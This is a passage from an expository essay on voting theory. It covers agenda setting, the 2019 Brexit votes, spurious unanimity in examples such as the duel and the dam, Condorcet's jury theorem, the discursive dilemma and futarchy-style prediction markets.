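The second voter supports the first change, and the third voter supports the second change, because a dollar is better than nothing. Each proposal passes two votes to one, and the setter ends up with nearly everything.

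The second voter should have anticipated this, and much of the early theory held that a setter loses most of her power once voters think ahead. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that this literature had assumed one particular kind of agenda. They argued that Congress and other legislatures often use other kinds, under which the setter keeps more influence.

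*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) goes further. In its model, voters are fully strategic and the agenda setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals, yet she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the policy starts. This requires, roughly, that for any policy other than her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it.

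The $90 example shows why foresight may not help. Suppose two votes remain, the shares are still equal, and only whole dollars count. If the first proposal fails, the setter will use the last vote to offer the second voter $31 and the third voter nothing, keeping $59. The third voter foresees this, so he accepts when the setter opens by offering him $1 and keeping $89. If he held out for more, the second voter would take the $31 and he would get nothing. The condition fails with a single budget line, because no increase can pass once the fallback reaches the median voter's ideal.

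Legislatures seldom produce anything like an 89–0–1 split. The political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases Riker used to show cycles and manipulation, and rejected nearly all of them. Ingham (2013) replies that Mackie greatly overstates his case, and doubts that deliberation makes such paradoxes rarer. In a theoretical paper, *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move policy towards the centre of voters' opinions than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

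McKelvey's theorem establishes that a path exists, but to follow it a setter needs good knowledge of everyone's preferences, enough rounds of voting and no rival who can make a proposal. Few setters have all three. The school superintendents needed only one proposal and a bad fallback, and the data contain clear evidence of that kind of power.

### Sharing out the right to propose

If the trouble comes from one person's monopoly on proposals, the natural remedy is to let others make them too. In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) suggests a procedure in which each member chooses between making a proposal and keeping a vote. If only one member proposes, the group adopts that proposal without a vote. If two do, the remaining members vote between their proposals, and if more do, a lottery first picks two. If nobody proposes, or everybody does, the outcome is decided at random.

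Among the five voters who favour tax rates of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 per cent, the one who wants 15 proposes it in equilibrium and the others keep their votes. If the voter who wants 30 also proposed his rate, he would gain nothing, because the other three would prefer 15. The group thus reaches the Condorcet winner without anyone needing to know in advance who the median voter is.

The procedure can go wrong when the number of members is even. Gersbach gives an example of four people with ideal points of −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extremists propose their own ideal points and the two moderates vote, one for each proposal, a coin toss picks −4 or 4. He fixes this by adding an artificial voter and holding further rounds of voting. He knows of no place that uses the procedure.

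In *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024), everyone votes, but each round a new proposer is drawn by lot and their proposal faces the previous winner. In the budget example, someone who wants 140 might win approval for it in the first round if the fallback is 40. But if someone who wants low spending is drawn next, they could get 60 through, because the median voter finds 60 and 140 equally bad. Proposing 100 is safer, since nothing can beat it. Under the paper's assumptions, two rounds are often enough to reach the median voter's preferred option.

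Both procedures depend on options that fit on one line, so neither is a cure for majority cycles.

### Brexit

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, or 51.9% to 48.1%. Leaving could mean anything from staying in the single market, as Norway does, to having no trade agreement.

Leave won by 1,269,501 votes, so the result would have reversed if about 635,000 Leave voters had switched. If 4% of Leave voters preferred remaining to a particular version of leaving, that version would have lost to Remain unless it attracted some Remain voters. So a majority could have preferred "Leave" to Remain even though no single version of Leave would have won. Nobody can tell from the count whether this was true, but a multi-option referendum would have given better evidence.

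Theresa May's government then negotiated one version and put it to the House of Commons for a yes-or-no vote. By law, the UK would leave without a deal if none was approved, which most MPs thought would be disastrous. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, that should have put her in a strong position. But the Commons rejected her deal three times in 2019, by 432 votes to 202 in January, 391 to 242 on 12 March and 344 to 286 on 29 March.

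One reason is that MPs did not agree on what would follow a rejection. Some who wanted a clean break expected to get one if the deal failed, while some who wanted to stay in the EU expected a second referendum. Both groups had reason to vote no, even though their expectations were incompatible. The model assumes that everyone knows the fallback, because a setter can use a bad outcome as a threat only if voters expect it.

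Backbenchers meanwhile arranged "indicative votes" to find out what the Commons would accept. On 27 March MPs voted yes or no on paper on each of eight options, and every option lost. Leaving without a deal lost by 400 votes to 160. On 1 April MPs tried again with four options.

| Option on 1 April 2019 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| A referendum to confirm any deal | 280 | 292 |
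| Single-market membership with a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
| Cancelling Brexit if necessary to avoid leaving without a deal | 191 | 292 |

The customs union proposal would have passed if two MPs had changed sides. The results could not establish that the Commons opposed every option, although many people read them that way. MPs voted on each option separately, so the customs union could have lost even if it would have beaten every other option in a two-way vote. The votes were also not binding, so an MP who wanted a second referendum could reject a customs union in the hope of something better, without immediate consequences.

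The 400 votes against leaving without a deal did not change the law either, so leaving without one remained the fallback until MPs legislated. On 3 April they passed a bill, by 313 votes to 312, that required the prime minister to ask the EU for more time. A week later the EU moved the deadline to 31 October.

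## Majorities that rest on conflicting facts

The MPs who voted down May's deal had conflicting expectations of what would follow. If all of them had expected a second referendum, those who wanted a clean break would have had good reason to back the deal, and the majority against it might have disappeared.

Agreement is spurious when people support the same option but hold conflicting factual beliefs, and would not agree if they shared the same beliefs. (Economists mostly write of "spurious unanimity", because they have mostly studied cases in which everybody agrees.) Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines a state whose citizens unanimously want to leave a union. Some want to leave because they believe independence will open their state to the wider world, and others because they believe it will isolate it. If the state leaves, whichever group is wrong will get the opposite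 of what it wanted.

### A duel that both men want

The standard example comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001). Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which means death, at −5. If a man puts his own chance of winning at p, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 to him, which is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6. In the example, each man is more than 90% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain more than 0.4 and both turn up.

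The two men's true chances of winning add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 5/6. An outsider can tell that at least one man is wrong without knowing who is the better shot. If the men agreed on any estimate of these chances, at least one would back down. Whoever wins, their payoffs add up to −4.

Conflicting beliefs do not make every agreement spurious. Suppose the men were fencing with blunt swords, and the wounded pride of losing counted as only −0.5 for each of them. Each would fight if he put his chance of winning above 1/3. Two overconfident fencers would disagree about who would win, but their agreement to fence does not depend on that mistake, because they would also fence if each put his chance at 50%.

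### Mongin's argument

It seems hard to object to giving people what all of them want. Arrow's theorem includes this as a condition, which economists call the Pareto principle. The philosopher and economist Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he had written in 1997, argues that the principle is too broad. He imagines an observer, such as a policy-maker, who must judge which option is better for society, and he relies on three premises:

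- The observer needs reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the other.
- The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
- The observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them, and may not add reasons of her own.

The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons. In the duel, each man's reason for fighting is that he himself will win. She cannot accept both reasons, and the third premise gives her no way to choose between them. So the men's agreement to fight gives her no reason to favour or oppose the duel.

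The second premise is the easiest to doubt. In its defence, Mongin points out that a preference may be a mere taste, that a smoker can prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him, and that a bridge everybody wants may redirect trade in ways nobody had considered. Many democrats would answer that what people want always counts for something. They could keep that view and still accept the weaker conclusion that agreement counts for less when it depends on somebody being wrong.

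Mongin also separates what people prefer from what they decide. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate, because the people are the source of the law, even if it isn't evidence that the decision is good. He says the real issue in politics is "spurious majority", which he calls "a familiar occurrence in the history of Western democracies". He doesn't think it discredits democracy, and he gives no examples. Finding examples would require surveys that ask voters what they expected as well as what they wanted.

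He does show that such cases are easy to construct. If two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. It doesn't follow that these choices often appear on ballots.

### The theorem and two ways round it

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who ranks options for society. He showed that if she and everyone else use the same probabilities and maximise expected value, the Pareto principle requires her to maximise a weighted sum of people's values. Hylland and Zeckhauser found in 1979 that this result no longer holds when people's beliefs differ, and Mongin confirmed their finding in a more general setting in 1995. According to Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Mongin's theorem shows that a planner who obeys the Pareto principle must copy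 one person's preferences unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same values.

The duel helps show why. Suppose the planner gives the first man's payoffs a weight of w and the second man's a weight of 1 − w. A win for the first man is then worth w − 5(1 − w) = 6w − 5, and a win for the second is worth 1 − 6w. If w is between 1/6 and 5/6, both values are negative, so she would not favour the duel whatever she forecast. To agree with the two men, she has to give one of them more than five sixths of the weight. The Pareto principle also requires her to follow the men on every other choice they might agree on, and by the theorem she can do this only by siding with one man completely.

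Making people less sure of themselves doesn't help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets each person consider many forecasts, some more plausible than others. The planner must still ignore somebody unless there is one forecast that everyone counts as most plausible. Two people whose best estimates of some event are 50% and 51% are enough to cause the problem, even if each takes the other's figure seriously.

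Weakening the Pareto principle avoids this problem. In the duel paper, Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. The paper proves that she meets this restricted condition exactly when her values are a weighted sum of people's values and her probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. The theorem allows negative weights. With equal weights, she opposes the duel.

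When a planner averages people's probabilities, the value she assigns to an option can depend on whether she averages before or after taking new information into account. Dietrich shows this by reworking the duel with different payoffs and having everyone learn that the second man does not own a better weapon after all. If the planner averages the men's original probabilities and then takes the news into account, the duel is worth about +0.08. If the men update first and she averages afterwards, it is worth −0.19. Dietrich proves that a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities where an ordinary average adds them, removes the inconsistency. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, prefer to separate the question of how to combine forecasts, which is about evidence, from the ethical question of how to weigh people's interests,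 because they see no reason why one theorem should answer both.

The restricted condition also offers little guidance on most real choices, because people seldom agree on every relevant probability. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest a more permissive test. Everyone involved must prefer the option given their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief.

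In their example of a bet, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Each stakes $1 and expects to end up with $1.33. The pot is only $2, so no single belief would let both expect a gain, and the bet fails the test. Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million, and she thinks it has a 90% chance of success. Barry thinks the chance is 30%, but he is happy to supply the money for half the profit because his expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree as sharply as Ann and Bill do, but their deal passes the test because both would expect to gain whether the chance of success was 30% or 90%.

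This test doesn't require knowing what anybody believes. In an equivalent version, a proposal passes if, for every way of weighting the people involved, their weighted total rises in at least one state of the world. The duel fails because, with equal weights, the duellists' total falls whoever wins.

### The dam and the pond

The dam vote has the same structure as the duel, with a third group added. Suppose the farmers are 90% sure the coming decades will be dry, and the hotel owners are 90% sure they will be wet. Why neighbours with the same weather records would still disagree so much is a separate question. The farmers expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4 from the dam. The hotel owners do the same sum with the weather reversed and also expect +0.4. The ratepayers expect −1, and the dam passes two to one.

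In fact one group gains 1 while the other two lose 5 and 1, so the town loses 5 in total whether the decades are dry or wet.

If the groups had shared a forecast, the dam would have failed, whatever the forecast was. The farmers want it only if the chance of dry decades is above 5/6, the hotel owners want it only if that chance is below 1/6, and the ratepayers never want it, so at most one group would have voted yes.

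Suppose somebody now proposes a storage pond, which is worth +0.3 to every group in dry and wet decades alike.

| Forecasts | Options on the ballot | Winner | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Dam or nothing | Dam | −5 |
| Disputed | Dam, pond or nothing | Dam | −5 |
| Shared | Dam or nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Shared | Dam, pond or nothing | Pond | +0.9 |

In the second row, the farmers and the hotel owners still expect 0.4 from the dam and only 0.3 from the pond. The dam beats both other options by two to one, so any rule that elects the Condorcet winner will choose it. In the third row, the town avoids the loss but has no new water supply. The town gets the pond only if it has both a shared forecast and the extra option.

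The case for the pond mostly doesn't depend on adding up the groups' gains and losses, because all three groups would prefer the pond to the dam if they agreed on any chance of dry decades between about 12% and 88%.

With other numbers, one repair could be enough. If the pond were worth 0.5 to each group, it would win even with the forecasts in dispute. If doing nothing were the town's best option, a shared forecast would be enough. The repairs can also reinforce each other, because a good alternative reduces the amount of persuasion needed. With only the dam on the ballot, one of the two groups has to become less than 83.3% sure of its forecast before the dam loses. Adding the pond raises that threshold to 88.3%, because the dam now has to be worth more than 0.3. Farmers who came down from 90% to 88% would value the dam at 0.28 and switch to the pond.

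### Whether another voting rule would help

A town that requires more than a bare majority still has no guarantee that the majority's members agree about the facts. The dam has exactly two thirds of the vote and the duel has everybody's support, yet the supporters of each disagree about the facts.

Even agreement on the voting rule can rest on conflicting beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025), some people favour an amendment and others oppose it, and both groups believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone would support a two-thirds rule for the vote, because each group expects to win under it.

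To avoid relying on such beliefs, Nakada and colleagues look for rules under which at least one voter gets the result they voted for more than half the time, whatever the pattern of opinion. If nobody does, the group could do at least as well for every member by always taking the opposite decision. Suppose a committee of nine needs a two-thirds majority to pass a proposal, and five members chosen at random favour each one. Every proposal fails, and each member is on the losing side five times out of nine. Nakada and colleagues prove that if any pattern of opinion is possible, the rules that meet the standard are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. Simple majority voting with an odd number of voters is one of them.

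This is a point in favour of plain majority rule, but it concerns how often people get what they vote for, not whether they are right about its effects. The three groups in the town, with one vote each, chose the dam by plain majority rule.

### Respecting people's own judgment

A liberal might reply that people have a right to act on their own judgment, and that a planner who dismisses a majority as spurious is claiming to know better than the voters. Gilboa and colleagues accept much of this in the duel paper. They don't say that society should forbid duels, and they allow that it might have no view on them. They claim only that if society does take a view, it can't cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel. Their claim rests on a difference between beliefs and tastes. A man who is sure that he will win a duel may well be mistaken, in a way that someone who prefers apples to bananas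 can't be.

In one example, Mary loves coffee and picks the cup she believes contains it. Everyone else is convinced it contains tea but doesn't mind which cup she takes. Mary prefers that cup and the others are indifferent, so a strict reading of the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer it too, even though everyone else expects her to be disappointed.

Society can reasonably leave the cup to Mary because only she has to drink it, but the town has to make one decision about the dam for all its residents. If it builds the dam, ratepayers will have to pay for it, including any who don't believe the forecast behind it. Respect for people's judgment is a good reason to hold the vote and abide by the result, but it doesn't make the result good.

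The liberal has a stronger case about who should correct the voters. An official with the power to set aside spurious majorities would have to know what the voters believed, and she could easily claim to know it whenever she disliked the result. The dam is unusually easy to judge because it fails under every shared forecast. If the payoffs were less clear-cut, the official would have to rely on her own forecast, which might be no better than the farmers'. Giving voters better evidence or better options carries less of this risk, since they still make the decision.

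### Agreement without shared reasons

People in a democracy often support the same measure for different reasons, and Mongin's argument would face a serious objection if it counted against all such agreements. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, defends what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, some because the species keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Likewise, people may want the law to protect labour unions for the sake of workplace democracy, industrial peace or basic rights.

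Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) is mainly about judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different philosophies. Sunstein says that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to a more specific question. He thinks agreements reached this way make a society more stable and let people show respect for one another, because nobody has to attack anybody else's deepest commitments. He suggests the same holds in democratic politics, but doesn't work this out in detail.

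The supporters of the endangered species law can all be right, because protecting a species can fulfil a duty, steady an ecosystem and preserve a source of medicine at the same time. The farmers and the hotel owners cannot both be right, because the same decades will not be both dry and wet. The lack of a shared reason in any coalition is no cause for alarm if all its members' reasons could be true together.

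Mongin would be stricter. In one of his examples, everyone knows that a bridge to a richer country will make life more convenient for the poor and end the traditional way of life. The "cynics" welcome the end of the old ways and regret the benefit to the poor, while the "sentimentalists" feel the reverse. Both groups think the bridge is worth it on balance. Mongin holds that the observer should not endorse even this agreement, because the groups' reasons are opposed. That seems to go too far, since both groups know what they are getting, neither will be disappointed, and most political compromises are similar.

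Some of the agreements Sunstein describes are more like the dam example. Legislators sometimes agree that regulations must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to decide what that means. If the law's supporters expected different regulations, some will be unpleasantly surprised, just as any particular version of Brexit was bound to disappoint some Leave voters. Sunstein points out that many large agencies could not have been created otherwise. A vague law may be better than no law, but the vote for it doesn't show which regulations people wanted.

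### Shared uncertainty and scattered information

A shared forecast may also help less than the dam example suggests. Suppose experts tell the town that the chance of dry decades is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and everyone believes them. The farmers can still plan for 90% and the hotel owners for 10%, so the dam can pass as before.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies people who hold a range of probabilities and withhold judgment when the answer depends on which one they use. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both put the chance of the first state between 20% and 80%. The reform's expected value therefore runs from −50 to +10 for each of them, so neither will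 say that the status quo is at least as good.

Society need not share Ann and Bob's hesitation, because the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total whichever state occurs. Ann hesitates because the first state may be likely and Bob because it may be unlikely, so their shared hesitation is spurious even though they hold the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner who always follows shared hesitation of this kind must ignore somebody's values, unless everyone holds the same single, precise probability. They propose following it only when people want the same outcomes.

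People can even share the same values and agree on the relevant probability, yet still agree on the wrong choice. Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this "complementary ignorance" in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. Someone draws a card from a shuffled deck with one joker. Alice and Bob can bet together that it is an ordinary card or that it is the joker, and will split any winnings equally. Alice privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red. Each now puts the chance of a joker at about 4%, so both want to bet on an ordinary card, even though a card that is neither black nor red must be the joker.

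The restricted Pareto condition requires the planner to follow both people's choice, because they agree on all the probabilities that matter for the bet. Their mistaken choice also passes the no-betting test, since they would still choose the same way if they both gave the joker a 4% probability. Averaging their probabilities for the joker gives 4%, when the right answer is 100%. Mongin and Pivato propose leaving the planner's probabilities unconnected to anyone else's. They admit that this is not a full solution, though it avoids giving a wrong answer.

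Alice and Bob would see their mistake at once if they told each other what they had learned. Sometimes people need to share only their conclusions. In an earlier example from Mongin, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each happens to draw a white ball, assumes the other drew a black one, and concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Either of them would have said "even" after drawing a black ball. So when they hear each other's conclusions, both can work out that they drew two white balls, and both change their answer to "even".

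## Settling facts by counting votes, and by other means

Alice and Bob could find the joker by talking, but a town can't pool its knowledge that way because nobody has time to hear everyone out. It can count opinions instead. If the residents voted on whether the coming decades will be dry, the majority's forecast might be more reliable than any one resident's.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet worked out when this would be true. In its modern form, his jury theorem assumes that:

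- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the group decides.
- Every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
- Voters are right or wrong independently, so one person's mistake is no clue to anyone else's.
- Everyone votes for the answer they believe.

Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the group more likely to reach the wrong answer.

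| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter's accuracy is 0.60 | Majority right, if each voter's accuracy is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Even people who all want the right answer can have reason to vote against their own beliefs. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a juror on a panel of nine who thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent people think he is innocent, which is more than she had expected, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a man they all believed guilty. But the reasoning only works for a juror who expects the others to vote sincerely, and in a large electorate most people probably care more about expressing an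 opinion than about the tiny chance of a tie.

### Shared sources

Independence is much harder to defend. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, but the voters may all have read the same forecast. If that forecast is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake.

The average of n independent votes has a variance proportional to 1/n. If every pair of voters has errors with correlation r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large, so the n voters carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a million voters are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. A second million would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 21 independent voters is right about 83% of the time.

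One response is to assume that voters' mistakes are independent given the influences they share. If everyone read the same forecast, for example, then once we know what it said, one voter's mistake may tell us nothing more about another's. But the theorem then also requires voters to be right more than half the time whatever the forecast said, even if it was misleading, which is implausible. Accounting for more shared influences therefore makes independence more plausible but competence less so.

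Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann repaired the theorem in 2013 by weakening its assumption about voters' competence. They assume only that any accuracy above one half is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it, so 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but they don't approach certainty. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the chance that the shared evidence points to the right answer, plus half the chance that it points to neither answer.

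Suppose voters share evidence that is sound three times out of four and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. That makes each voter right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's best case, but a huge electorate is right only 75% of the time, because it almost always follows the evidence. Past a certain size, a town would gain more from a second, separate source of evidence than from more voters. Some social media platforms apply a similar idea by giving extra weight to fact-checking notes rated helpful by users who usually disagree.

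### Errors that lean one way

A vote can reach the right answer even when most voters don't know it. Suppose 10% of a million voters know the right answer and the rest choose between two answers by coin toss. The right answer gets about 55% of the vote, and chance will almost never shift that by even a quarter of a percentage point. But if 56% of the uninformed voters choose the wrong answer, it wins with 50.4%.

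The economist Bryan Caplan argues that people's real errors do lean in one direction. In a 2002 paper he compared the answers of economists and the American public to the same survey about the economy. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, reports that the economists worried much less than the public about foreign aid and corporate downsizing, and more about slow productivity growth. Better-educated members of the public gave answers closer to the economists', and differences in age, income and ideology did not explain the gap.

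Caplan's explanation is that some false beliefs are pleasant to hold and cost voters almost nothing. If a policy would cost a woman $1,000 and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, voting for it costs her a tenth of a cent on average, so she has little reason to give up a comforting belief in the policy.

The argument depends on economists being right when they disagree with the public. That is a reasonable assumption on many factual questions, but economists take similar courses and read the same journals, so their errors are correlated too. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, whom Hanson also cites, had a higher opinion of the public. They found that on most domestic matters, where rival elites supply information, collective opinion comes close to what fully informed citizens would want. They worried more about foreign affairs, where a government may control the information,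 as one would expect if shared sources are the main problem.

### Groups of different problem-solvers

Another argument for large groups is about finding answers rather than choosing between two given ones. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that describes conditions under which a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones.

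In a small invented example, four designs for a reservoir are worth 0, 5, 8 and 10. Ann can improve either of the two worst designs to the one worth 8, but no further. Bill can't improve the two worst, but he can turn the 8 into the 10. From a random starting point, Ann reaches 8.5 on average and Bill 6.25, so Ann is the better designer. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 8.5, while Ann and Bill together always reach 10.

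Hong and Page assume that nobody can find the best solution from every starting point, but that for any inferior solution, somebody can improve on it. If the pool of candidates is large enough, the top performers are all copies of the best one, so they get stuck at the same solutions. A large enough random group is almost certainly varied enough that whenever some members get stuck, another can improve on their solution. In their computer simulations, random groups also beat the best performers, though typically by only about two points out of 100.

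The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used this result to defend democracy. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content, because its assumptions already guarantee that a big enough mixed group will succeed and that the best performers are identical. Patrick Grim and colleagues later reran the simulations on problems where similar solutions have similar values, and groups of top performers often beat mixed groups.

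A more basic difficulty for a divided town is that the model assumes everyone agrees on which solutions are better. Farmers and hotel owners who want different things from a pond would keep undoing each other's "improvements". The theorem gives some reason to invite different kinds of people to design the pond once the town has agreed on what it is for.

### Voting on the premises

If voters are good at some questions and bad at others, the town could put the factual questions to a vote and derive the decision from the answers. Suppose three councillors agree that the town should build a dam only if the coming decades will be dry and a dam would pay for itself in dry decades.

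| | Will it be dry? | Would a dam pay if it is dry? | Build the dam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all voters alike, settle each proposition in the same way from people's judgments on that proposition alone, and always give a complete and consistent result.

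The council therefore has to choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose there are 101 voters, each with an independent 60% chance of being right about each premise, and both premises are true. A vote on the premises gets both right about 96% of the time. But on average only 36% of voters accept both premises, so a vote on the conclusion approves the dam only about 0.2% of the time. If either premise is false, both methods will nearly always reject the dam.

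This is a strong case for voting on premises when voters understand them. *Jury Theorems* points out that voting on the conclusion works better if people are better at judging that. A farmer may judge well whether a dam would help him even if he can't forecast rainfall. The choice between the two methods also gives the agenda setter another way to influence the result. In the table, a mayor who wants the dam should ask about the premises, and one who opposes it should ask for a yes or no on the dam itself.

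### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Whether the coming decades will be dry has the same answer for everyone, but whether the dam is good for a resident depends on who she is. In the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, Ahissar argues that this difference affects who should vote on what. If the correct vote is the same for everyone and voters know little, they do better by electing representatives. If the correct vote depends on each person's own interests or values, direct voting tends to do better, even when people are only slightly more accurate than chance.

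The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a similar division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner air. Parties offer packages of aims and win seats in the legislature in proportion to their votes. The legislators negotiate a compromise among the aims, then work with officials and experts to devise laws that achieve it. At the next election, citizens judge whether the legislators pursued the aims they had promised.

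Christiano divides the work this way because he thinks citizens have an equal claim to decide their society's aims and have enough time to form a view on them. Few citizens can acquire the specialist knowledge needed to work out the means. His proposal doesn't give the knowledgeable more votes, so it is less vulnerable to David Estlund's objection to rule by the knowledgeable, which is that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

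The scheme would also leave the options open. If the town voted for "a reliable water supply at the lowest cost", its engineers could propose a pond that nobody had thought to put on the ballot.

The main objection is that people can't choose aims without knowing facts. How reliable a water supply residents want depends on what it costs, and they may object to a dam that floods a cemetery however well it supplies water. Supporters can reply that citizens may include costs and forbidden methods among their aims, and may revise them as they learn more. This is a fair reply, but it means voters must do some of the factual work the scheme was meant to spare them.

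Losers may also refuse to trust the experts. Christiano later answered that citizens don't need to follow the science themselves, because parties, interest groups and newspapers have people who understand enough of it to check the experts' claims. Expert opinion can then rule out policies that depend on theories no serious specialist accepts. This works best when the rival sides' experts agree on something, and less well if citizens trust only their own side's experts. Hannon and Woodard suggest in *Political Epistemology* (2025) that party loyalty often shapes factual beliefs.

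### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would hand the factual work to a betting market. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, argues that putting today's experts in charge would fail because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. A market lets anybody claim expertise, and those who are wrong lose money. His proposal works like this:

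1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. It could start from GDP and add health, leisure or the environment. Public agencies calculate it after the fact.
2. Anyone may propose a policy for a fee. Hanson suggests $100,000, refunded ten times over if the policy passes.
3. Traders buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on future welfare. One market counts only if the policy passes and another only if it fails. The exchange cancels all the trades in the market whose condition is not met.
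4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, for example over two consecutive weeks, the policy becomes law. A further market can veto it by predicting that it will look harmful under the definition of welfare in force a year later.

Suppose the town's measure adds up the three groups' gains and losses. The dam then scores −5 in both dry and wet decades, so traders would reject it whatever weather they expected. The pond would pass if somebody proposed it. The market has a single price for each option, so it can't approve the dam by combining one group's belief in dry decades with another group's belief in wet ones.

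The case for markets rests mostly on their record as forecasters. Hanson cites studies in which betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. People could check those forecasts fairly soon, but predicting a law's effect on welfare over decades is a harder test.

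#### Who chooses the measure

Elected representatives choose the measure, so the old quarrels return when they choose it. If the measure counted only farmers, the dam would pass whenever traders put the chance of dry decades above 5/6. A majority could also add a huge bonus to the measure for building its favourite road. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, and says that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

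People would also have a strong reason to distort the welfare figures. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to this problem, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Hanson replies that much already depends on GDP, which rich countries measure fairly honestly. He adds that several agencies could calculate welfare separately and the median could be used.

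The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. Hanson expects representatives to improve the measure gradually by comparing the choices that different definitions would lead to. The veto market is meant to catch mistakes they have not yet corrected. Both ideas are sensible, but they imply that people discover part of what they value by seeing what a definition leads to.

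#### Whether the losers would trust it

A market shows the losing side a price but doesn't explain why they lost. Hanson answers that anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and that rich people who trade without better information will lose what they spend. This is less reassuring to supporters of a policy that the market keeps rejecting, because the exchange cancels their bets each time and they never get paid for being right.

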